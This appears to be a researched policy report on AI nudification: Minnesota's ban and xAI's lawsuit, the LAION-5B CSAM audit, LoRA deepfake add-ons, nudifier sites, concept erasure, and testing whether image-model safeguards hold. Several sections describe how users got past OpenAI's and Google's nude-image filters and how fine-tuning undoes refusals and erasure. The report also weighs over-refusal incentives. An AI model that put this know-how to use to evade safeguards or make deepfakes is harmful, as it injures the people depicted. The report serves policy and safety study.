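Minnesota's legislators passed House File 1606, the state's nudification ban, by 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). It became law on 7 May 2026 and took effect on 1 August. It prohibits website operators, software developers and others from allowing users to create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. MPR News (2026), in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, calls it the first ban of its kind in the United States.

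Each violation of Minnesota's law carries a penalty of up to $500,000, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, AI Challenge Watch's page tracking the lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds that victims can sue for damages. Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that xAI's complaint describes the law as a strict-liability rule. On this reading, the company is liable if a user manages to create a prohibited image, regardless of what the company knew or intended.

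| | EU ban | Minnesota ban |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must not do | Supply a system made for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it without adequate safeguards | Allow users to create such images |
| Effect of good safeguards | A general-purpose system stays lawful | None, on xAI's reading |
| Effect of a report | The provider must correct the misuse | None needed for liability, on xAI's reading |
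| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $500,000 per violation |
| Who can act | The AI Office and national authorities | The state, and victims who sue |
| Position in early December 2026 | Applies since 2 December | On hold since 2 October |

Strict liability is attractive because the state doesn't have to prove that a filter was below the industry standard, and a company can't escape liability by commissioning a favourable test. Lawmakers often impose it for dangerous products because the maker is best placed to prevent the harm and insure against it. But the maker of an image generator doesn't fully control what users get it to produce, so it can be certain of complying only by removing the feature.

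### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued Minnesota on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. The company called it an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", as CBS News reported. American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and usually require the government to show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. A law is overbroad if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with the speech it may legitimately prohibit. A court can strike down an overbroad law as a whole, even though some of what it prohibits deserves no protection.

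xAI's examples of protected speech include pictures of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear, according to TechSpot. The company also calculated that a business whose users made 100,000 prohibited images could owe $50 billion. The examples are not very strong, because a court could exclude many of them by reading "intimate body part" narrowly. (The EU avoided the problem by listing the body parts it meant.) The penalty is a better argument. A business that had let its users make 100,000 fake nudes would attract little sympathy, but the prospect of such a sum would also affect a careful company deciding which lawful pictures to allow.

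The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that xAI had challenged the entire law before anyone enforced it. Under *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, a company bringing such a challenge must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. The state argued that xAI had effectively conceded that many applications were constitutional and had not come close to showing that the unconstitutional ones outweighed them. This is a strong defence of the law as a whole, since most people who nudify a stranger's photograph are not making satire or art. It would help the state less if a company challenged a fine over one harmless picture.

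The U.S. Justice Department intervened on 18 August. It took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but it argued that the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. Minnesota's law does go further, though that alone doesn't make it unconstitutional. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish intimate images or threaten to, while Minnesota penalises companies that let people make them.

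On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing, which suggested that it did not expect irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest strongly favoured the state. An earlier MPR News (2026) report quotes him as saying that the constitutional issues "are complex", and he left them for later. He then refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

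The 8th Circuit, the regional appeals court, did suspend it on 2 October, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. Neither court had by then decided whether the First Amendment allows Minnesota to ban these tools, so the state's early wins and xAI's later one reveal little about the answer.

In its appeal, xAI said that Grok's image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. A regulator applying the EU's test would have to check that claim, which would be central to the case. The claim would make no difference under strict liability once a user had got past the protections.

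### Refusals before anything is made

A company that fears liability for generated images may refuse to make lawful pictures, just as a host that fears copyright liability removes lawful posts when in doubt. Suppose each picture earns a company $0.05 and a prohibited one always costs it the full $500,000. Refusal is then cheaper whenever a request has more than a one in ten million chance of producing a prohibited picture. If the state penalised only one prohibited picture in 10,000, the threshold would rise to one in 1,000, which could still rule out many requests for swimwear advertisements, life drawings or pictures for medical teaching.

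*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the law had changed Grok in the state before the September ruling. Supporters of the law see this as evidence that a ban can change a product within weeks, whereas takedown leaves the product unchanged. But a company could also respond to a ban by suspending its image feature altogether instead of judging individual requests, which would stop every lawful use too.

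The EU's test should cause fewer needless refusals, because a provider whose safeguards are already adequate gains no legal benefit from refusing more requests. But the provider can't be sure which safeguards count as adequate. It may have to pay 7% of its turnover for filtering too little, and it faces no penalty for filtering too much. The recitals name lawful uses that should remain available, but Article 5 gives a refused user no right to an explanation or an appeal. False reports could lead to more needless refusals, for example if someone repeatedly reported a tool's lawful artistic nudes as misuse and the provider tightened its filter to be safe.

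The overbreadth objection is weaker against a narrow ban on realistic nudes of identifiable people who haven't consented. Such images have few legitimate uses, so the ban should restrict lawful users very little. The objection is much stronger against a loosely defined ban, or a ban on an ability that many people use lawfully, such as writing code that tests computer security. It is also a reason to prefer the EU's safeguards condition to strict liability, even though the condition makes cases slower and harder to prove.

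Over-refusal will be difficult to measure because there is no public archive of prompts that AI systems refused. Urban and colleagues could examine doubtful copyright notices because Google had sent copies to a public archive of those notices. The Commission could partly fill the gap by using its guidelines to ask providers to test their filters on a fixed set of lawful requests, then publish the share refused alongside the share of prohibited requests that got through. Publishing both figures would expose a provider that blocked prohibited requests by refusing everything.

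## Open-weight image models and the sites that share them

The EU's and Minnesota's bans work best against a company that can change its own system. The developer of an open-weight image model can't change the copies that people run on their own computers. A hosting site can take down the model file at a given web address, much as it would a picture, but the copies on people's computers keep working. The training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 included images of child abuse. Some months after the model's publisher removed it from the website Hugging Face, people were still downloading it from there over three million times a month.

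### Base models and add-ons

A base model, such as Stable Diffusion or the newer Flux, can draw almost anything except the faces of most private individuals. Users can make it draw a particular face with a small add-on file, usually made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one of the model's tables of parameters, W, has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, or 9 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin tables, B with 3,000 rows and 16 columns and A with 16 rows and 3,000 columns. The software then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A have 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many as W.

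*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people could make such an add-on from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a consumer computer with a good graphics card. People share these add-ons on hosting sites, mainly Civitai, which specialises in image models, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models of every kind. Others sell services built on these models. Ding and Suresh count over 200 "nudifier" services that rely on open-source models, and over 1,700 paid services that make deepfakes to order.

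Removing an add-on leaves the base model intact, and anyone with 20 photographs can make another. Removing the base model from a site doesn't disable the add-ons, because the people who use them already have the base model.

### The LAION-5B audit

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, with their captions. The non-profit LAION published it for training image models, and Stable Diffusion's developers used parts of it. Anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures from the links, because the list doesn't contain them.

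In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began searching the list for CSAM. Someone outside Stanford had reported suspicious material in it but couldn't get anyone to act. Thiel combined several kinds of matching (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*), which he explained in an interview (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*).

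1. He took the links that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be explicit and submitted them to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing service. PhotoDNA fetched and checked the pictures, so he never had to download them.
2. He sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally look at them and confirm what they showed.
3. He searched the list for pictures with similar content to the confirmed ones and ran those through PhotoDNA as well. For pictures that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, he used software from the child-safety organisation Thorn that looks for previously unknown CSAM, and sent the likeliest ones to Canada.
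4. He compared the exact fingerprints in LAION's records with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

At PhotoDNA's default limit of five queries a second, checking every link would have taken nearly 37 years, so Thiel had to choose which ones to check. He found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, though the pictures may have been online when developers trained their models. He told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30% higher, and that his gut feeling was two to five times higher.

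Stanford reported the links to the American and Canadian child-protection centres so that the websites hosting the pictures could delete them. Ordinary takedown suited the pictures because each had a web address. The dataset was harder to deal with. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that no central authority hosts the data behind an open dataset, which makes it difficult to clean the dataset or stop its distribution.

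LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the audit. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. An earlier warning would have let LAION act sooner, but its leaders had discussed the possibility of CSAM in their datasets as early as 2021, according to 404 Media. Thiel says that checking the links with a child-safety organisation at the start would have caught all the known images.

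Thiel had expected that deleting the bad links would be enough. He then realised that the dataset's public change log would list the deleted links and so serve as a directory of CSAM. LAION compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints and found 2,236 links to suspected CSAM. To hide these among other deletions, it also removed about 65 million links that its filters had flagged as suspicious. LAION released the cleaned dataset on 30 August 2024. People with an old copy can compare the two versions and delete everything missing from the new one, without learning which links led to abuse.

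The true number could be higher than 2,236, because exact fingerprints miss altered copies and images that nobody has reported. LAION calls the figure a strict upper bound because many of the links were probably dead.

### Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5

LAION could not force anyone to clean an old copy, and cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models. He called Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a toxic base-level model" and wanted sites to stop distributing versions of it without safeguards. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he said in Fortune (2023), naming Civitai as an example.

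A case study by Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 "a uniquely high risk". The model's developers had trained it on explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, as well as some CSAM. An image model can combine things it has learned separately, so it might still have been able to produce CSAM even if its developers had removed every abusive picture before training. The Stanford report said that the CSAM probably had some influence on the model's output, but not necessarily a drastic one.

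Runway, a New York company, removed its copy of the model from Hugging Face eight months after the audit, in the same week that LAION released its cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code it no longer maintained, with no mention of child safety. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, a user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, told others to use a different copy. Hugging Face still hosted other copies, and people evidently used them, since Hawkins and colleagues were writing after Runway's removal when they gave the figure of three million downloads a month.

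Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, had already asked Hugging Face to remove this model in 2022, when Runway published it. Stability AI said the model was leaked intellectual property, then withdrew the request. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion thread on the site, users argued about who owned the model.

A site may still have reason to withdraw a model that people can get elsewhere. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database argues that even harmless uses of Stable Diffusion 1.5 revictimise the children whose abuse images were used to train it. On that view, a reputable site should not offer the model, even if removing it would not make it harder to get.

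### Add-ons that imitate real people

Hawkins and colleagues made the best-known count of add-ons and other model variants that imitate real people. They collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times, or about 430 times each on average. Four-fifths had the LoRA tag. Many of the people imitated were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

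They also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face, excluding those with few downloads. Just over 2,000 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of these imitated women. Civitai hosted about nine in ten of them.

The number of downloads is not the number of fake nudes, or even of users. One person can download hundreds of models, and one model can make any number of pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai banned explicit pictures of real people, so they had a reason to be coy. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and so could not test what the models produced. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study. Google sells closed image generators that compete with open ones, but the counts come from public records that others could check.)

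One suggestion is that banning the most active uploaders could help. The most prolific of the 2,804 uploaders had shared 975 models, under 3% of the total, and about half had shared just one.

People who want to target someone they know may need a hosting site only for the base model. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan and found that 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Some of the difference may be because the earlier research looked at nudification platforms and model repositories, where famous faces attract the most downloads. People can also pay for a private add-on. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for sexual AI services on the freelancing site Fiverr, some from sellers who would train an explicit model to order.

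### What the hosting sites changed

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour duty covers images rather than the models that generate them, so a woman who finds a model add-on made to generate her likeness probably has to rely on the hosting site's own rules. When Hawkins and colleagues checked, Hugging Face prohibited content that represented people without their consent to its publication, yet it hosted nearly 200 of the deepfake models they found. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so an uploader could stay within Civitai's rules by advertising such a model with clothed pictures.

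Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, after years in which such models had multiplied. It needs to take card payments, and it changed its rules quickly under pressure from payment companies. It deleted at least 50,000 of the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then re-uploaded some 5,000 of them to Hugging Face and shared software that copied them there in batches. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about how it would moderate them. If the two figures are comparable, about nine in ten of the deleted models did not reappear on Hugging Face, though some may have gone elsewhere.

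A complete ban is easy to enforce because the site doesn't have to judge consent. But it also removes models whose subjects consented, and payment companies give those people no way to appeal.

Keeping a deleted model off a site is harder than keeping a deleted picture off. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that sites mostly wait for someone to flag a harmful model. Some sites block uploads that match a list of models known to be optimised for CSAM, but these lists use cryptographic hashes, so a trivial change to the file gets it past them. A site's staff in the United States also cannot legally test whether a suspicious model produces CSAM. Civitai says it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Hawkins and colleagues take this as a sign that active enforcement can work, but nobody knows how many attempts got through.

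### What nudification apps depend on

Most people who want a fake nude pay a website rather than install a model. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, collected lists of such sites from campaign groups and "top nudifying apps" articles until no new names appeared. They found 24 sites, of which 20 were still working in July 2024. Two researchers independently recorded the features, prices and payment methods of the first ten and agreed closely, so one of them examined the rest alone. The researchers uploaded no photographs, so the study describes what the sites advertised, not how well they worked.

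Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Half said the user needed the consent of the person shown, but none checked. Nine offered to place the person in a sexual scene. At the cheapest paid level, a fake nude cost 31 cents on average and as little as 6 cents.

All the sites were businesses that relied on other companies. The table combines the study's results with the publication Indicator's audit of 85 nudifier sites, which Ding and colleagues cite.

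| Point of pressure | How many sites relied on it | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 | Move to a less careful host |
| Sign-in | Google on 53 of 85 | Register users by email |
| Payments | PayPal on 8 of 20, credit cards on 7 | Cryptocurrency, which 17 already accepted |
| Advertising | 8 of 20 paid affiliates to bring in customers | New accounts and links |
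| App stores | None of the 20, which all ran in a browser | None needed |
| Access to another site's model | 5 of 20 sold it | Run an open model instead |

Pressure from payment companies looks less promising against these 20 sites than it was against Civitai. Gibson and colleagues recall that researchers once helped to halt a spam network by identifying the three banks that processed its profits. But if PayPal, the card companies and similar services refused to serve the 20 sites, only three would be unable to take money. Five already took only cryptocurrency, and the other 12 could fall back on it. Those 12 would surely lose customers who don't own any, which is presumably why most sites still offered other methods. The sites that took cryptocurrency used companies that make such payments easier, and those companies could also refuse to serve them.

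Hosting is more concentrated, with two companies serving nearly three-quarters of the sites in Indicator's audit. A host can also take a whole site offline, as happened to MrDeepFakes when it lost its service provider. App stores have a lot of control over apps but none over websites, though Apple and Google could still withdraw their sign-in buttons from those sites.

Advertising matters because these sites need people to find them to make money. The affiliates whose commissions Gibson and colleagues could see received 25% to 50% of the revenue from customers they brought in, which gave them a strong incentive to promote the sites on social media. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* recommends removing the sites from search results. It counted almost 21 million visits to 31 sites in May 2025, and found that when someone removed a tool, others quickly uploaded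 new versions that used its name to attract users.

If only one company acts against these sites, their operators will mostly move to another, but pressure from several companies at once would raise operators' costs and lose them casual customers, who probably include many of the schoolchildren. The five sites that sold access to their models, for $20 to $299 a month, deserve particular attention because closing one could disable other sites that resell its service. Companies can make mistakes about which sites are abusive, so Gibson and colleagues want them to distinguish abusive sites from lawful sexual expression before cutting anyone off.

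### Should the developer pay?

Kale and colleagues want legislators to make people liable for intentionally developing or distributing models meant to undress children in images. Few people would defend someone who builds such a model. There is much more disagreement about whether the developer of a general-purpose base model should also be liable.

The argument for holding developers liable is that they choose the training data and are the last people who can change every copy of the model, since only one copy exists before release. Stable Diffusion's developers could have left out explicit pictures, or pictures of children. If they face no consequences for that choice, they have little reason to take more care next time.

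In *Stable Safety*, Stability AI defends its approach by saying that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood" and that the licence for its most capable models prohibits unlawful use. It also distinguishes the versions it developed alone from earlier ones, which matters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because Runway published it. The licence is a weak safeguard because it gives the company grounds to act against a user it can identify but doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

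The main court cases against Stability AI concern copyright. In August 2024 a federal judge in California let a group of artists pursue a claim that the company induced infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion. In November 2025 the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' argument that the model was an infringing copy of its photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty sought to appeal. The argument over copies could also matter for sexual images, because if a model counted as a copy of its training pictures, possessing one trained on CSAM might be a crime.

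Broad liability would also threaten a lot of lawful work. Hawkins and colleagues labelled 10,991 Stable Diffusion variants, and judging by their names and descriptions, about 90% were neither overtly sexual nor imitations of an identifiable person. The share for Flux variants was 69%. Small companies can adapt an open model without paying a large competitor for access or asking its permission. If developers were liable for whatever strangers did with altered copies, most would probably keep their models closed, and only rich companies could risk releasing one.

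Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it. He suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, but concedes that a company that hosts its own model can more easily add controls later.

The best rule would probably make developers liable for careless decisions before release, such as failing to check training data against lists of known CSAM, and make people who alter a model later liable for their own changes. The EU's ban similarly depends on whether misuse requires "significant technical modification", though 15 minutes of training on 20 photographs hardly fits that description. Kale and colleagues would also require developers to disclose whether they had filtered their training data for CSAM, so that a court or hosting site could find out without waiting for another audit.

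## Removing an ability from a trained model: methods, test results and proof of repair

A company that controls its model can try to repair it by filtering requests and outputs, training the model to refuse, or changing what it has learned. None of these has reliably stopped determined users from getting an image model to make a kind of picture they want. In one careful test, researchers removed about 94% of the pictures of children before training, and the model could still draw the kind of child they asked for within about a dozen attempts. Filtering has worked much better for specialised knowledge in a text model. Proving that a repair works is a separate problem, since a model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of one in 1,000.

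### Filters and refusal training

A prompt filter is a separate program that checks a request before the model runs. An output filter checks the finished image before the user sees it. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI uses both, with text classifiers to screen requests and a second model to evaluate the images. Filters are popular because an operator can add one without changing the model. But the model keeps the ability, so the user receives whatever the filters miss, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters.

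Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests too. This mostly changes when the model uses an ability and leaves the ability in place. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps of further training or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this general kind. (A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters.)

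Other repairs aim to remove the ability from the model. A developer can filter the training data before building a model, or erase a concept from a finished model by changing its parameters (weights). A developer can also discard the finished model, filter the data and retrain from scratch.

### Erasing a concept

In 2023 Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published an influential erasure method called Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It needs no new pictures, only a description of the concept to erase. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which still uses ESD as a baseline for newer methods, gives its training objective. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

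L = E ‖ε(x, c, t) − [ε₀(x, t) − η(ε₀(x, c, t) − ε₀(x, t))]‖²

Image models of this kind start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step t, guided by the prompt. In the formula, x is the noisy, half-finished image and c is the concept to erase, such as nudity. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise ε₀, and the copy being repaired predicts ε. E is the average over many images and steps.

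1. The frozen copy predicts the noise twice, with the prompt c and without any prompt.
2. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture.
3. The method takes the prediction without a prompt and moves it the opposite way, by η times that difference. This is the target.
4. Training adjusts the other copy until its prediction with the prompt c matches the target.

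Suppose that, for one of the numbers that make up an image, the frozen copy predicts 0.5 without the prompt and 0.7 with it. The prompt adds 0.2, so if η is 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. After training, asking for the concept pushes the image away from it.

The formula covers only the response to the chosen concept. *CRCE* (2025) criticises it for ignoring related concepts, some of which should also be removed and others kept. Developers also have to choose which parameters to change. Changing only those that connect the prompt's words to the picture suits the removal of an artist's style. Nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so ESD has a broader version for such cases. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) warns that this version can seriously degrade the model's other concepts.

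Later results were discouraging. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) found that ESD was poor at suppressing offensive words inside generated pictures and incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which generates images differently. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) showed that further training could bring erased concepts back, and concluded that current methods do not remove them permanently. This kind of recovery is less of a concern for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, as long as it doesn't let customers train the model further.

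### Why deleting the data is not enough

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, explains why deleting bad data and retraining a model guarantees little about what the new model can produce. Retraining removes the influence of the deleted data. But these models are useful because they can go beyond their training examples, so the new model may still produce something similar from what it learned elsewhere.

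Cooper and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model can draw a recognisable Mickey because the data included people's own photographs of the character, from places such as Disney World. The developers could delete those photographs too, but it isn't clear where they should stop. To remove Spider-Man, they might end up deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

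The CommonCanvas result could be explained by incomplete cleaning, since pictures of Mickey were still in the data. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem by training image models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people wearing glasses, with no picture that showed both. Given enough training data, the models could draw blonde people wearing glasses. The same applies to models trained on separate pictures of children and pornography, the combination that made Stable Diffusion 1.5 so risky.

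### Taking children out of the training data

One way to prevent that combination is to keep one of its elements out of the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping children out of datasets that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They could not lawfully or ethically generate CSAM, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses.

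Researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in pictures. The best method found 93.9% of the pictures that people had labelled as showing a child. If 7% of a dataset of two billion pictures showed children, that method would miss about 8.5 million of them.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on datasets of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, with and without filtering. They paid people to judge whether the images showed a child wearing glasses. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, an attacker needed 12 attempts on the filtered model trained on the smaller dataset and 9 on the one trained on the larger. More sophisticated attackers needed 9 and 7 attempts, respectively. Needing 12 attempts implies that between 22% and 24% of individual attempts succeeded.

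With filtering, the children in the pictures looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without it. That may make the model less useful to some offenders, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

Further training almost cancelled the effect of filtering. Afterwards, an attacker needed one more attempt with the filtered model than with the unfiltered one when the models were built from the smaller dataset, and no more when they were built from the larger. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues chose a Pokémon character that did not exist when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after further training, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data offers limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

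Glasses may be a poor substitute for nudity, because CSAM involves bodies and poses that these tests did not cover. The researchers acknowledge this but cannot legally check. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones, though the researchers expect larger datasets to make the combination easier, since more pictures of children would slip through the filter. They tested data filtering alone, whereas a company would normally filter prompts and outputs too. An earlier team removed people of all ages from its training data and then could not get its model to draw anyone. Filtering can apparently work if the developer gives up enough of the model's other abilities, but few customers would want an image generator that can't draw people.

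### Keeping dangerous biology out of a text model

O'Brien and colleagues got a far better result with text when they trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training set, and the filter removed all the flagged documents. For the final stage of training, one version of the filter passed flagged documents to a classifier, which put harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

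On one type of test, the filtered models did no better than chance at questions about this kind of biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

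Anyone who always chose the longest answer on the standard multiple-choice test would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model that had learned none of the biology might therefore have looked dangerous, so the researchers first dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

Filtering removed the knowledge, but the models could still answer questions about a relevant passage when the researchers included it in the prompt, as a search engine might. Another safeguard, added after training, largely prevented this, but none of the defences the researchers tested withstood a combination of attacks.

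The two studies probably got different results because the researchers were trying to remove different things. A model can't easily work out specific laboratory findings from general biology, but it can draw a child wearing glasses by combining two very common things. Making fake nudes is more like drawing that child, so the success of the biology study offers little reassurance about image generators.

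### Safeguards that failed in 2026

In January, systems from OpenAI and Google refused prompts that Grok accepted. In October, researchers reported that they could still get nude images from both companies' recent models. Their method worked fairly consistently, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026). Kern reports in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026) that newer models may be even more vulnerable than older ones. These results don't contradict January's, because the January prompts were written to test Grok, while the October researchers were looking for a way past OpenAI's and Google's own filters.

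Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites the way OpenAI and Google block prompts for sexualised deepfakes as an example of the safeguards that the EU's new ban calls for, but notes that people can get round these blocks. Blocking plain requests probably prevents a great deal of casual abuse, since most people who asked Grok for such images in January did so in plain words.

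A case from earlier in the year shows how hard it is to tell when a repair is finished. In May the British security company Mindgard reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could produce sexualised and violent images. OpenAI apparently had not responded when Mindgard published its findings, according to Malwarebytes, but it answered the BBC. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) reports that OpenAI then added safeguards, and that the researchers found other ways round them. Mindgard makes its living by finding such failures, so it has an interest in publicising them, but OpenAI evidently took the report seriously enough to change its system. Blocking the reported method was worth doing, but it may not satisfy the EU's duty to correct misuse.

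A new version of a model can also undo an earlier repair. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated tests from the spring on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Their tests concerned disinformation, but testers can check any repair the same way, by keeping their prompts and running them again on each new version to see whether anything has changed.

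### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a company says it has repaired its generator, and a tester sends 3,000 harmful requests without getting one prohibited image. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. For n clean trials, the upper limit is about 3/n.

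If users send 3 million harmful requests, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce 3,000 images. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 3,000. Lowering the limit to one image in 3 million requests would take 9 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Someone also has to check the pictures. If the tester uses the same classifier as the company's output filter, the check will find no failures, because that classifier has already passed every picture the tester sees.

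The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the test requests resemble what users will send. Users who adapt break the second assumption. Suppose the tester used only known wordings, and someone later discovers a new one that works half the time. If 1% of the 3 million requests use it, they will produce 15,000 images, five times the supposed limit. That share is likely to grow as people pass the wording on. More trials with the known wordings would not have revealed the problem, and as Creţu and colleagues point out, nobody can test every possible prompt.

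One proposed test measures how long a particular kind of attacker would need to succeed. If each attempt takes ten seconds and one in 1,000 works, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts, or just over eight hours, for a 95% chance of success. That would put off most people, but not someone willing to leave a computer running overnight. For the attack to take 20 years, only about one attempt in 21 million could work. Showing this would take about 63 million trials with no successes, as many as the attacker could make in those 20 years. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit requests or close accounts. A company that hosts its model can, which slows attackers down, although determined ones will open several accounts.

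Before a report is closed, the tester should repeat the reported method with many variations, add prompts that the developer has never seen, and give skilled people time to attack the repaired version. A large number of trials without harmful output is not convincing on its own. The tester should state which version was tested, and the company should repeat the test when it changes the model or its filters.

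For CSAM, hardly anyone can run such a test directly. Kale and colleagues explain that American child-protection hotlines are allowed to hold CSAM but not to test whether a model can generate it. Law enforcement is allowed to test but often lacks the money or expertise. Developers either use substitutes or avoid testing. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions carry out secure, limited tests. This seems necessary for a regulator to check a company's claim that it has fixed such a fault.

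*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* recommends that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, since no method gives perfect results. This is sensible as long as testing the repair counts as one of those steps. Otherwise a company could add a filter, never check it, and still claim to have taken reasonable steps.

### What repairs cost lawful users

Stricter filters catch more of the material they target but also wrongly flag more of everything else, just as hosts that remove posts when in doubt take down legitimate ones. Creţu and colleagues measured this trade-off on about 10,000 pictures of people when they compared ways of finding images of children in training data.

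| What the software examined | Pictures of children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Adding captions to the picture-only method would find about 100 more of the 1,675 pictures of children but wrongly flag about 2,000 more of the 8,262 other pictures, or about 20 mistakes for each additional correct removal. These were training pictures, not users' requests, but anyone deciding how strict to make a prompt filter faces a similar choice.

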